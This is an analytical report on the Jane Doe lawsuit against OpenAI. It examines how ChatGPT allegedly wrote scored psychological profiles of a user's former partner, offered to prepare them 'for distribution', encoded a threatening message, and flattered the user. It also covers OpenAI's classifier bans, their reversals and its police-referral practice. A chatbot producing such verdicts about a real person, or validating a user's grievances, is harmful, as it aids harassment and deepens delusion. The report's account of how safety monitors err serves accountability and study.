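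Some of these labels may have come from the user. The list of his skills that he had ChatGPT write is also credited to an "Analytical AI Framework", this time with "strict mode, zero embellishment". Because the label appears on documents about such different subjects, it looks like part of a template or a standing instruction. People often tell chatbots to act as expensive experts because they hope for better answers, and the hourly rate could come from such an instruction. If so, ChatGPT took on the role of an expert at his request, but it would still have written clinical verdicts about a real woman it had never examined.

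In an email to Doe on 2 August, he wrote that he believed she had "meant it in good faith" when she urged him to get help, and that "despite the numeric disparity" he did not think she was pathological. "Pathology by Projection" describes the same concern as "weaponized concern" and abuse. This difference is the best sign in Doe's exhibits that ChatGPT went further than he did. It is not conclusive, because the report is undated and he may have been kinder in an email to her than in his instructions to the chatbot.

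Edelson PC alleges that GPT-4o excused the former partner's obscene insults to Doe as a "strategic move" to spare them both further distress. He gave Doe much the same excuse in an email of 13 July, when he apologised and called the insults a "ruse" to make her stop trying to help him. He may have learned the excuse from ChatGPT, or ChatGPT may have put his own excuse into grander language.

Report number 13 ends with an offer to prepare "a PDF version for distribution". Doe's lawyers don't quote this line in the complaint or the emergency application, although nothing else in the exhibits comes closer to showing ChatGPT helping to circulate the reports. The offer suggests that ChatGPT treated sending other people a psychological profile of a former girlfriend as an ordinary next step. However, chatbots often close with offers of this kind, and the word "distribution" may have come from the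 user, whose list of skills was already marked "for Distribution".

### Where the reports went

Doe told OpenAI in November that the user had sent the scored analysis to her family, friends, business associates and managers, and to his entire family. Edelson PC lists colleagues and clients as recipients too, and says the wider harassment reached her elderly parents and contacts in several states and countries. Doe has not submitted statements from any of the recipients, so there is no direct evidence yet of what they thought of the reports.

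She swears that she lived in constant fear, had panic attacks and changed every part of her daily routine. At one point she contemplated suicide, thinking it would protect the people she loved. Her lawyers add that she could not sleep in her own home, avoided public places and changed her contact information. They also claim continuing damage to her business, but give no amount and name no lost client.

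When Doe wrote to OpenAI on 13 November, two days before the first voicemail she lists, she already described severe distress, humiliation and anxiety attacks. These injuries must therefore have come from the reports and the other harassment up to that point, rather than from the later threats. Her fear for her life is harder to attribute to the reports, since her account of it also covers the weeks of threats that followed.

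### The threats

Doe accuses the user of many acts that he could have committed without ChatGPT, using a telephone and email. The table shows the role her lawyers say ChatGPT played in each act, excluding their general claim that it fed his delusions.

| Date | What the user allegedly did | ChatGPT's alleged part |
|---|---|---|
| By 2 August 2025 and afterwards | Sent psychological reports to Doe and people she knew | Wrote the reports |
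| 15 November | Left a voicemail accusing her of harming young people | None |
| 30 December | Left a voicemail asking if she was alive or "6 feet under" | None |
| 31 December | Left a voicemail warning that she had little time to get away "with your legs intact" | None |
| 31 December | Sent Doe and her family an encoded message saying she had disappeared | Encoded the message |
| 6 January 2026 | Texted her to ask who was going to kill her | None |
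| Undated | Spoofed her company email, contacted former employers and disclosed private medical information | None |

(Spoofing an email address means making messages appear to come from it.)

The encoded message was in Base64, a standard way of rewriting computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The word "Cat", for example, becomes "Q2F0". Anyone can convert text in either direction on free websites. The user told Doe and her family to "paste it into any AI", so he evidently had chatbots in mind. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) claims that he used ChatGPT to encode the message, but in the paragraph of her declaration cited for this, Doe swears only that he sent it.

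If he did use ChatGPT, a safety filter might not have flagged the sentence saying that Doe "has since disappeared" and that he had no evidence she was alive. On its own, it could come from someone worried about a missing person. A system that connected it with his reports on the same woman would have had much better grounds for stopping him.

Edelson PC goes further in its opening pages, accusing OpenAI of having "encouraged his constant and overt death threats". The sentence is about the company's failure to act on Doe's email, so the lawyers may mean that the company encouraged him by neglect. If they mean that ChatGPT urged him to threaten her, none of the listed acts supports the claim. They quote no reply in which the chatbot suggested, drafted or approved a threat, and converting a sentence into Base64 assisted him without encouraging him. "Constant" is also too strong for five messages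 in 52 days, although four of them came within eight days around New Year. Only the voicemail about her legs names an injury, but after months of harassment Doe had good reason to take the other messages as threats to her life.

Doe's lawyers make a similar leap in the emergency application. They write that ChatGPT "began consulting on violent plans against third parties", but they cite only two conversation titles in a screenshot, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Volokh, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy, thinks the second probably refers to the user's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates their unborn children. The user's own list of papers supports that reading, since it includes one on fetal asphyxiation from maternal sleep apnea. "Violence list expansion" could refer to planned violence or to a list of wrongs he attributed to the medical industry.

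A more defensible version of the argument is that the reports strengthened his belief that Doe had wronged him, and that this belief led him to threaten her. That is plausible, but his July emails also point to other causes. He dated his fear for his life to February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that he "included" Doe in this fear after she stopped answering him, which suggests that he began to suspect her at least partly because of her silence.

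### The rules he broke

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, prohibit using its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". Edelson PC quotes two further prohibitions, one on profiling people, or distributing their private or sensitive information, without authorisation, and another on evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including "social scoring".

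A table that gives a former girlfriend 26 per cent for her integrity is a clear example of social scoring. If the user circulated the reports as Doe says, he was also harassing her and distributing private information. Defamation is less certain for some passages, because a percentage for "Relational Integrity" is too vague to be true or false. But the statement that she lied in answer to a particular question is a factual claim that could be false.

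Doe's lawyers say these policies applied "at all relevant times". That is doubtful for the wording they quote, which took effect only at the end of October. By then the user had been producing reports for about three months, and OpenAI had banned him and let him back in. The company's earlier rules, published in January 2024, also barred users from sharing its output to bully, harass or defame others, so he was probably in breach from the start. For the rule on social scoring, Doe's lawyers will need to show what the version in force that August contained. The dates do not affect her complaint about November, when the quoted wording was in force.

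Such rules are hard to enforce. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it acts when it detects someone potentially using its tools to plan or carry out violence, and that it may revoke access. A request to analyse a former partner looks much less alarming. Many people ask chatbots why a relationship ended, and a filter that blocked them all would also block people trying to work out whether a partner was abusing them. The user did most of the harm by sending the text to others, which OpenAI would not normally see. In this case, however, he sent the company a link to one of the reports himself, and Doe later described the reports to it. OpenAI has since revised its rules again, and the changes in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) include clearer requirements for high-stakes uses.

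### Whether the chatbot changed the harm

According to Edelson PC, the speed, volume and apparent authority of the reports made this harassment "qualitatively different" from the ordinary kind. The claim about volume is the easiest to accept, because an angry person could write either of the two full reports in an evening, but dozens would take far longer. The user told OpenAI, about his medical papers, "I'm writing them so fast I don't even have time to read." Someone working at that speed can send accusations he has barely read, and the woman they concern has to explain each one to her family or her employer.

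The effect of the reports' apparent authority on recipients is less clear. Some readers would see the hourly rate and the invented terminology and conclude that the sender was unwell. The copies in Doe's exhibits also carry a ChatGPT notice that the content "may be unverified or unsafe". But even a client who believes none of it has read about her private life and may decide to avoid any involvement. That harms Doe, though a badly written letter from a stalker could cause the same harm.

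The reports may have had more authority with the user than with anyone else. Doe made this point in her November email, writing that authoritative-sounding documents validated his beliefs and made his stalking "more extreme and unpredictable". His remark about the "numeric disparity" supports her, because he treated the gap between his score and hers as a finding even though the scores came from material he had selected.

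The 2025 study of sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues gives this idea some experimental support. It found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described manipulation or deception. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more. The participants were not stalkers, and the experiments measured attitudes and intentions rather than behaviour over months. The findings make it more likely that ChatGPT hardened the user's view of the breakup, but they cannot show that it led him to threaten anyone.

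Much of the public evidence on chatbots in stalking and partner violence still consists of individual cases. One of the most recent is the lawsuit of James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that he sued OpenAI and Altman in November 2026, accusing ChatGPT of helping his estranged wife plan his murder. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports his allegations that ChatGPT fuelled her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to kill him. His account is as untested as Doe's, but he accuses the chatbot of planning the actual violence. Doe would need to find something comparable in the chat logs to support the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the threats against her.

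## The "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag, the ban and the restored account

OpenAI banned the user in August 2025 after accusing him of activity involving weapons of mass killing, not for harassing Doe. It rejected his appeal within hours and restored his account the next day. Doe argues that the company knew he was dangerous and gave him ChatGPT back anyway. Nathan Mubasher, an outside lawyer who commented on the complaint for Daily Journal, called the reactivation its "most striking" claim, because a human being had made the decision "with full information". The emails are good evidence of the ban and the reversal, but not of what information anyone had.

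### The emails in order

On 28 August OpenAI told the user it had found "ongoing activity" in his account that its policies did not permit. It gave one category, "Mass Casualty Weapons", and cut off his access immediately. The notice, as Edelson PC quotes it, did not mention any particular message or conversation. He appealed at once. OpenAI replied that its team was reviewing the details and that a high volume of requests might delay the answer. Later that day it told him it had upheld the ban "after carefully reviewing your account" and would consider no further appeals.

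On 29 August OpenAI wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologised for any inconvenience and promised him "uninterrupted access" from then on. (A heading in the complaint puts the reversal two days after the ban, but the dates in the text make it one.)

OpenAI restored the account without his Pro subscription. He wrote to the company's Trust and Safety team, which enforces its rules, to demand an explanation and "monetary credit", and complained that the apology did not match the "rigor" of his "scientific oversight". Two days later he wrote again, saying that more than 48 hours had passed since his account had been "accused of Mass Casualty Weapons and blocked". The second email linked to the "Behavioral Score Report", the ChatGPT document that rated Doe at 26 per cent and named her in full. He described the report as "AI scientific research" and said the idea came from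 "the greatest relational abuse" he had ever suffered.

On 31 August, Trust and Safety answered as if he had a login problem, telling him to check that he was using the correct account and to send a screen recording if the trouble continued. His reply began, "I NEED HELP VERY FAST, PLEASE. PLEASE CALL ME!" He said that it was a matter of life or death and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, and he added a long list of files with his own remarks in capitals. After the entry for a paper on anti-smoking themes, he had typed, "WHAT IF ANTI-SMOKING IS A FRAUD? OH WOW". Edelson PC quotes no answer to this email but says that OpenAI later restored his Pro access.

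The login advice was therefore OpenAI's reply to a subscription complaint that contained a strange link. The more alarming email came later, and it is not known whether or how OpenAI responded to it.

### How OpenAI bans an account

OpenAI looks for rule-breaking with automated systems, including classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harassment or violence. When one of these systems flags an account, trained staff review it, according to OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety. They are supposed to consider the surrounding conversation and patterns over time, because an automated system can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the person meant. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, send the case for a deeper investigation or ban the user, who can then appeal.

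That description dates from eight months after the ban. An earlier one, in OpenAI's European transparency report for 2024, said that the violations behind account terminations "typically" came from manual review and that a "human agent" reviewed appeals. But the report also described an automated system that counts each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. For 2025, the year of the ban, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives only a general assurance that human oversight supplements the automated tools. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that staff "may" review flagged content.

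Doe's lawyers say that an automated system banned the account and a person restored it. They inferred that the ban was automated, since OpenAI did not tell the user how it had found the activity. If the company followed its usual practice, one person probably approved the ban and another read the appeal. In that case, three people might have judged the account in two days, two of them against him. It is also possible that nobody read his conversations at any stage.

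The choice of a ban suggests that OpenAI took the matter seriously. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked reply as the company's typical response, and reserves bans for "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances. None of the emails that Doe's lawyers quote mentions an earlier warning.

However, they put too much weight on the wording of the emails when they treat "carefully reviewing" as an admission that OpenAI had studied the account and confirmed the danger. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, another banned user quotes a rejection with the same statement that the company would consider no more appeals. He had seen the identical sentence in other people's cases and doubted that a human had reviewed his. He could be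 wrong, since a person who has read an account closely can still send a standard letter, but the letter isn't evidence that anyone did so.

The apology was probably a standard letter too. Almost a year later, in the summer of 2026, another user whose account was restored received the same two sentences, as quoted in the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*. That user also lost a paid plan when the account was restored. So the user in Doe's case probably lost Pro as a side effect of the deactivation, not because OpenAI still had doubts about him.

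Edelson PC argues that OpenAI apologized and withdrew the punishment but never withdrew the finding that he had engaged in "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. This reads a lot into a form letter. Most people told that a company banned them "incorrectly" will understand that they had not done what it accused them of. The lawyers also put "mistake" in quotation marks when they describe the reviewer's decision, but the word appears in none of the OpenAI emails they quote.

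The complaint that the apology encouraged him is more convincing. He already believed that experts had wronged him, and now a large company was admitting that it had too. He may well have taken this as proof that he was right about the rest. But the ban could have reinforced the same belief, since he thought powerful people were watching him and could easily have blamed them for a sudden accusation about weapons.

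### Why OpenAI might have changed its mind

The emails don't explain why OpenAI sent a final refusal and then apologised the next day. A second reviewer may have read the flagged conversations and found nothing about weapons. The user may have reached someone by another route and received a quick favour as a customer on an expensive plan. Or OpenAI may have found a fault in its system and restored a group of accounts without reviewing each one.

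OpenAI could plausibly have restored the account as part of a group. In a June 2026 status notice, it admitted that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and said it was restoring them and resolving the effects on subscriptions. The notice doesn't establish that a similar fault occurred in August 2025.

Each explanation would affect Doe's case differently. If a reviewer read beyond the flagged messages and saw the reports about her, Mubasher's comment is fair and OpenAI has a serious problem. If the reviewer read only the flagged messages and they were harmless, the decision looks reasonable, if narrow. If OpenAI restored the account as part of a group, no "safety" team member ever considered this man. OpenAI could then deny that it had knowingly readmitted a dangerous user, but it would have to defend reversing a weapons ban without checking, after it had upheld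 that ban on appeal.

### Was the category a secret?

In a footnote, Doe's lawyers write that OpenAI has never publicly disclosed its "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier, and that it appears nowhere in the company's policies or safety documents. They seem to be right about the name, at least in the places a banned user would look. OpenAI's help page about deactivated accounts lists common violations such as child exploitation, scams, and "violence and self-harm", but has no separate entry for weapons.

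OpenAI did address weapons publicly, though. Its usage policies that took effect two months after the ban prohibited developing, procuring or using weapons, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for software developers, says the company added automated checks for dangerous material with GPT-5 and sorts requests by level of risk. A developer whose requests repeatedly reach a high level gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. This procedure applies to developers, so the one for ChatGPT subscribers may differ.

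According to the same footnote, the existence of a dedicated flag "strongly suggests" that such content is a widespread problem on ChatGPT. That doesn't follow, because a company has good reason to watch for even an extremely rare danger if a single case could kill thousands of people.

Some of the flags were probably genuine. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting that hundreds of users had sought such instructions since the summer of 2025, and that OpenAI suspended their accounts. Even a thousand people would be about one in 800,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users that autumn. According to the same reporting, executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. Doe's former partner, who wrote all day about breathing and called it science, could easily have looked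 like one of those researchers.

### What the reviewer could have seen

The most damaging sentence in the complaint concerns the person who restored the account. Doe's lawyers write that the account this reviewer examined identified people the user was stalking, and that two of its conversations were titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" and "Violence list expansion". Many readers will imagine an employee seeing the second title and restoring the account anyway.

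The only evidence for the titles is a screenshot that the user sent Doe on or about 25 September, nearly four weeks after the restoration. ChatGPT lists the most recently active conversations first, and this user was producing documents faster than he could read them, so a title visible in late September probably belonged to a conversation he had started or continued that month. An older conversation is possible, but Doe's lawyers offer no evidence that either conversation existed in August.

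Their own filings are also inconsistent on this point. Later in the complaint, they cite the same titles as evidence that his delusions were "continuing to escalate after OpenAI restored his account", which fits the September date much better. In the emergency application, Doe mentions the screenshot only after describing her report of 13 November, so a reader could think he sent it that winter. OpenAI's records should show when each conversation began.

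The title about suffocation is less sinister than it sounds. Volokh guessed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* that it referred to the user's sleep apnea theory, and the list of files the user sent OpenAI strongly supports him. One file analyses the claim of "400 Million In-Utero Asphyxiations Per Night", and the user's comment beside it says this is how often a mother chokes her baby in the womb. The title probably refers to calculating that number. "Violence list expansion" has no such obvious explanation.

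Doe has better support for the allegation that the account contained her name. By 2 August, the user had told her that he was making psychological reports on both of them, so a reviewer who read widely at the end of the month could have found mentions of her. But OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information for privacy reasons, and a reviewer who only had to decide whether the weapons flag was correct might have opened just the conversations that triggered it.

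### A true alarm or a false one

The flag may have been right, since the user may have asked ChatGPT about explosives, poisons or something worse. If he did, the two decisions against him on 28 August were correct and the apology was a mistake. The phrase "ongoing activity" suggests more than one message. Doe's lawyers say his arrest the following January "confirmed" the original ban, because charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon are "squarely consistent" with the risk OpenAI had identified.

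The charges are weaker evidence that the flag was correct than they seem. A person can threaten to bomb a building without knowing how to make a bomb or asking a chatbot about one, and an assault with a deadly weapon may endanger only one person. A system can also misjudge what a man is writing and still, by luck, flag someone who later becomes violent. Checking whether this flag was correct would require reading what he had typed by 28 August.

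The flag may instead have been a false alarm set off by his writing on breathing, though this is conjecture. The titles of his files contain many of the words one would expect in a discussion of chemical or biological attack. They include "Aerosol Mechanics, Airway Biology, and Training Insights", "Controlled Stimulus Exposure and Airway Adaptation" and an "Emergency Executive Report" on a "Fetal Hypoxia Catastrophe" (hypoxia is a lack of oxygen). A program trained to detect plans to spread something harmful through the air could easily flag, by mistake, a man who thinks there are hundreds of millions of suffocations every night. Repeated hits would not make the flag much more reliable, since he constantly returned to the same subject and would have triggered the same error each time.

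The timing also fits a false alarm. GPT-5 and its new checks arrived in August 2025, and a new detection system often makes more mistakes until its operators have adjusted it. Other users have since complained of similar bans. In a 2026 forum thread, *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, a user attributes his ban to a single question he asked a later model. He denies making biological weapons, though his own word is the only evidence for this.

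False alarms are almost unavoidable when a system searches a huge number of people for a very rare kind of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10 million accounts and that 100 of them belong to people seriously interested in weapons of mass killing. A good classifier might flag 90 per cent of the dangerous accounts and only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would find 90 of the 100 dangerous accounts but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

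Human review improves matters without solving the problem. Say that reviewers clear 99 per cent of the harmless accounts and uphold the flag on 90 per cent of the dangerous ones:

| | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Banned after human review | 81 | about 100 |

Even after review, more than half of the banned users are harmless, so the company needs an appeals process and should expect to apologise fairly often. The reviewers have also cleared nine dangerous people, who go back to using the product. More lenient reviewers would clear more harmless users, but also more dangerous ones.

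The real error rates may be much lower or higher than these. Under the heading "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" in its 2024 report, OpenAI describes how it trains and checks its reviewers but gives no error rate for account terminations. Even an exact average would not show whether this flag was correct, because the user's account was not a random one. A flag is much more likely to be correct when the user has asked how to make nerve gas than when he has a theory about snoring.

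OpenAI's records could settle it. The most useful would be:

- the messages that set off the flag, with their dates, and the category and score the system gave them;
- any notes by the people who approved the ban, rejected the appeal and reversed the decision, or proof that nobody did;
- a list of other accounts restored on 29 August, which would reveal a group correction.

Doe asked the court for the chat logs and for OpenAI's internal communications about the flag and the reinstatement. She needs both because the logs could show whether the user had been asking about weapons, but not what a reviewer read or why OpenAI restored the account.

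### What a false alarm would not excuse

Even if the flag was completely wrong and OpenAI was right to restore the account on 29 August, the company would still have to explain how it handled the emails that followed. In one of them, the user sent Trust and Safety a link to a document that scored his former girlfriend's honesty under her full name. The reviewer could not have considered that email on 29 August because the user had not written it yet. The email also raised a question of harassment, which falls under a different rule, so clearing him of interest in nerve gas would not have settled it.

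OpenAI may have had an earlier chance to catch the report on Doe. The company's 2024 transparency report states that it automatically checks ChatGPT conversations shared by link for harassment, among other categories. If OpenAI still did this in August 2025, the report on Doe probably went through the check when the user created his link. The clinical vocabulary may have helped it pass, since "Relational Communication Fidelity" sounds nothing like an insult or a threat.

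Doe's lawyers overstate how clear the emails were. They write that anyone at OpenAI reading the one with the link "would have immediately understood" that the user was fixated on her, but the employee would have had to open the link first. The text around it was hard to follow, and the user was mostly asking for his subscription back. A support worker with a long queue could have dealt with that request and ignored the rest. The login advice may also have been automated.

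The next email is harder to excuse. "Life or death" alone might have been the exaggeration of a customer who had lost access to something he paid for, but he also begged for a phone call, claimed that his work saved lives and admitted that he was writing 215 papers too fast to read them. Five days before the login reply, OpenAI had published its example of a sleepless man who thinks he is invincible, as a warning of what ChatGPT might miss. This customer sounded much like that man, and he was writing directly to the company's safety staff three days after they had banned him over weapons.

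OpenAI could have acted on the two emails without banning him again. It could have opened the link, disabled it and sent him a warning, all measures that OpenAI lists in the 2024 report. It could also have asked a reviewer to look at the whole account, this time for harassment. These steps would not have required a diagnosis or much work.

Doe's claim of negligent entrustment, which is liability for supplying a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it, depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known. The emails are also more useful to her than the flag here, because she has copies of what her former partner sent the company after 29 August but can only guess at what it saw in his conversations that day.

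## Doe's report to OpenAI and the company's practice on warning others

The user wrote to OpenAI again on 13 November 2025, nearly eleven weeks after it had restored his account. He sent an email titled "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY" to the company's Trust and Safety and support addresses. He claimed that the medical industry had been filling the literature on breathing with errors for over a century, that government agencies ignored him, and that the evidence was on OpenAI's platform. He blind-copied Doe, who forwarded the email to the same two addresses later that day with her own report.

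### The report and the reply

The subject line of Doe's report began "ChatGPT Enabled Stalking & Harassment". In the text that Edelson PC quotes, she named the user, gave the email address associated with him and called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker". She described the psychological reports and the people who had received them. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently, offered more documents and said she could discuss the matter immediately. She also urged the company to consider how this kind of harassment affects women.

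The quoted passages contain no threat of violence, because the first voicemail came two days later. They also don't mention the August weapons ban, though mentioning it might have led OpenAI to look up his old file. Doe did not ask the company to call the police or warn anyone. Her lawyers added those demands in April 2026.

OpenAI answered the next day from its support address. It called her report "extremely serious and troubling", said that it prohibited harassment and stalking, and assured her that it was "carefully reviewing the information provided". The reply was signed with only a first name, "Jomar", and included no contact details, and Doe heard nothing more.

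Her lawyers also say the reply promised "appropriate action". They use the phrase in the opening pages of the complaint and in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026), where they cite the reply itself. Their longer description of the reply in the complaint mentions only the careful review, so the phrase probably comes from a sentence they left out there. It would not have committed OpenAI to much, since a company can review a report and decide that no action is appropriate. Doe does not allege in the complaint that she delayed going to the police because she relied on it.

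The claim that OpenAI then "did nothing" is partly an inference. In the application's statement of facts, her lawyers write more cautiously that the company took no action "she could see". They say his account was active and unrestricted until they intervened in April, so OpenAI evidently did not ban him for long, if at all. It might have read some of his conversations and closed the case, or sent him a warning. Or the support worker might have acknowledged the email without anyone in Trust and Safety reading it.

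Doe warned OpenAI once, though some accounts say three times. The number probably comes from the complaint, which says the company had received "three separate signals" by mid-November: its own automated flag, the user's strange emails and Doe's report. Her lawyers may have added to the confusion by writing in the application that OpenAI refused to intervene "despite repeated warnings". The number matters because ignoring the same woman three times would look like indifference, while poor record-keeping could explain a failure to connect her one report with the flag and the emails.

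### What a company can do with such a report

A company needs some assurance that a stranger's report is true before acting on it, because abusers can send reports too. A man might accuse his former partner of stalking to get her account closed, or in the hope that the company will reveal something about her. The user in this case already had the material for a false report, because ChatGPT had written him papers that described Doe as the abuser. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* warns that the company may act against people who submit "manifestly unfounded notices", but a skilful false report would not fit that description.

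Doe's report was unusually easy to check. She had forwarded an email the user had sent OpenAI the same day, and few strangers could have obtained a copy. Searching Trust and Safety's correspondence for his email address should have found that email and the link he sent in August to the report on her, without anyone opening his private conversations.

Reading the user's conversations is a bigger step, because people tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else, and one email from an outsider is a weak reason to read months of them. A reviewer could have searched the account for Doe's name and read only the conversations that mentioned her. If ChatGPT wrote the reports, as she alleges, that search would probably have shown a breach of the harassment rules. The earlier weapons flag would have justified looking further.

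OpenAI could then have warned the user, suspended him or closed the account. A suspension would inconvenience an innocent user, but the company can reverse it. It may not protect the victim much, however. A banned stalker can open another account or switch to another chatbot, and he may guess who reported him and retaliate. This is a good reason to ask the person reporting what she wants before acting. Doe had already said she wanted a permanent ban.

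A call to the police is harder to undo. If officers go to the home of a frightened and delusional man, he or they can get hurt. Doe could also report the stalking herself, but OpenAI could have added the content of the conversations, which might have shown the police a danger that her evidence did not.

Telling Doe that she was a target would have added little, since she had told OpenAI so herself. She had even received the user's copies of the emails about the weapons ban. Seeing his conversations with ChatGPT could have helped her if they revealed a plan. Her lawyers allege, without having seen the logs, that he was also writing about other people. For any such people, a warning might have been the first sign of danger.

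### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI had described its practice in its post of 26 August 2025. Its systems pick out conversations for reviewers to check, and if the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may" refer the case to the police. It said it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

The passage covers dangers that OpenAI detects itself and does not explain how the company handles reports from victims. Doe's November report would probably not have met the standard for referral to the police, because she described humiliation and psychological harm but no physical threat. Stalking often builds up over months, so a rule that requires imminent violence will miss much of it. But OpenAI could suspend someone for harassment without an imminent threat.

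Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that users were "incensed" to learn that OpenAI scanned conversations and might pass them to the police. Less than six months later, the company faced much greater anger for not reporting a case to the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

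OpenAI had banned her eight months earlier. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to two Canadian ministers, reports that several times in June 2025 the company's automated systems flagged conversations in which she described scenes of gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, and the company decided against it.

British Columbia alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* describes a complaint that similarly alleges the company rejected two recommendations to refer the account. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning". Both accounts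 could be true, since employees may have wanted to report her even though the case fell below the company's written threshold.

Canada's government quickly summoned OpenAI's safety officials, as The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026) reported. They met Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, and three colleagues on 24 February. The ministers were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, and the justice minister threatened new legislation.

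Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Solomon. She defended the June decision by citing what the company "could see at that time". She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

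O'Leary added that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for calling the police. It had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago", and it no longer waited for a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before acting. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account to the police under the new criteria.

Her dates are awkward for OpenAI in Doe's case because, if "several months" before February means autumn 2025, the looser criteria may already have applied when Doe wrote to the company in November. Those criteria would not necessarily have required OpenAI to call the police, since it still looked for a risk of imminent violence. But the company had by then accepted that a dangerous person may not describe a plan in a chat, which was a good reason to take a victim's information seriously.

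### What OpenAI has changed

O'Leary made four promises:

- to keep strengthening the criteria for police referrals, with Canadian advice, and to be transparent about its reporting;
- to set up direct contacts with Canadian police;
- to direct users in distress to help in their own area;
- to get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, and to review periodically the thresholds that trigger its automated systems.

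None of them deals with reports from people like Doe. The last comes closest to her needs, because she wanted the user kept off ChatGPT permanently. Solomon went further, telling Altman that OpenAI should recheck every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 5 March). A similar review of American accounts would have included the August flag on Doe's former partner, a month before his release from jail.

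In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI said that when it bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It also said that it "may contact others" in some sensitive cases. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more formal arrangement for this, which the company began to introduce in May. An adult can nominate a friend, relative or carer, whom OpenAI may notify if its systems and reviewers identify a concern about that user. This could help someone who knows he is prone to mania and nominates a contact in advance. It would not warn a stalking victim unless her stalker had nominated her, which is unlikely.

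It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now calls the police more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests from January to June 2026, but requests from authorities don't measure how often the company volunteered information. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation. Reporting on that scale is easier when an illegal image is itself the evidence, whereas someone has to work out whether a violent sentence is a threat, a line from a novel or an angry exaggeration.

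The dispute over OpenAI's practice continued after the letter. According to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 2 May that OpenAI employees had raised alarms over failures to report violence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) notes that British Columbia claims the company never delivered its promised reforms. That remains an allegation, and the Trusted Contact feature and the April post show that OpenAI made at least some changes.

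### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Families of the victims sued OpenAI in California on 29 April 2026 (Urquhart, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*). Thirty more plaintiffs, including survivors, later brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

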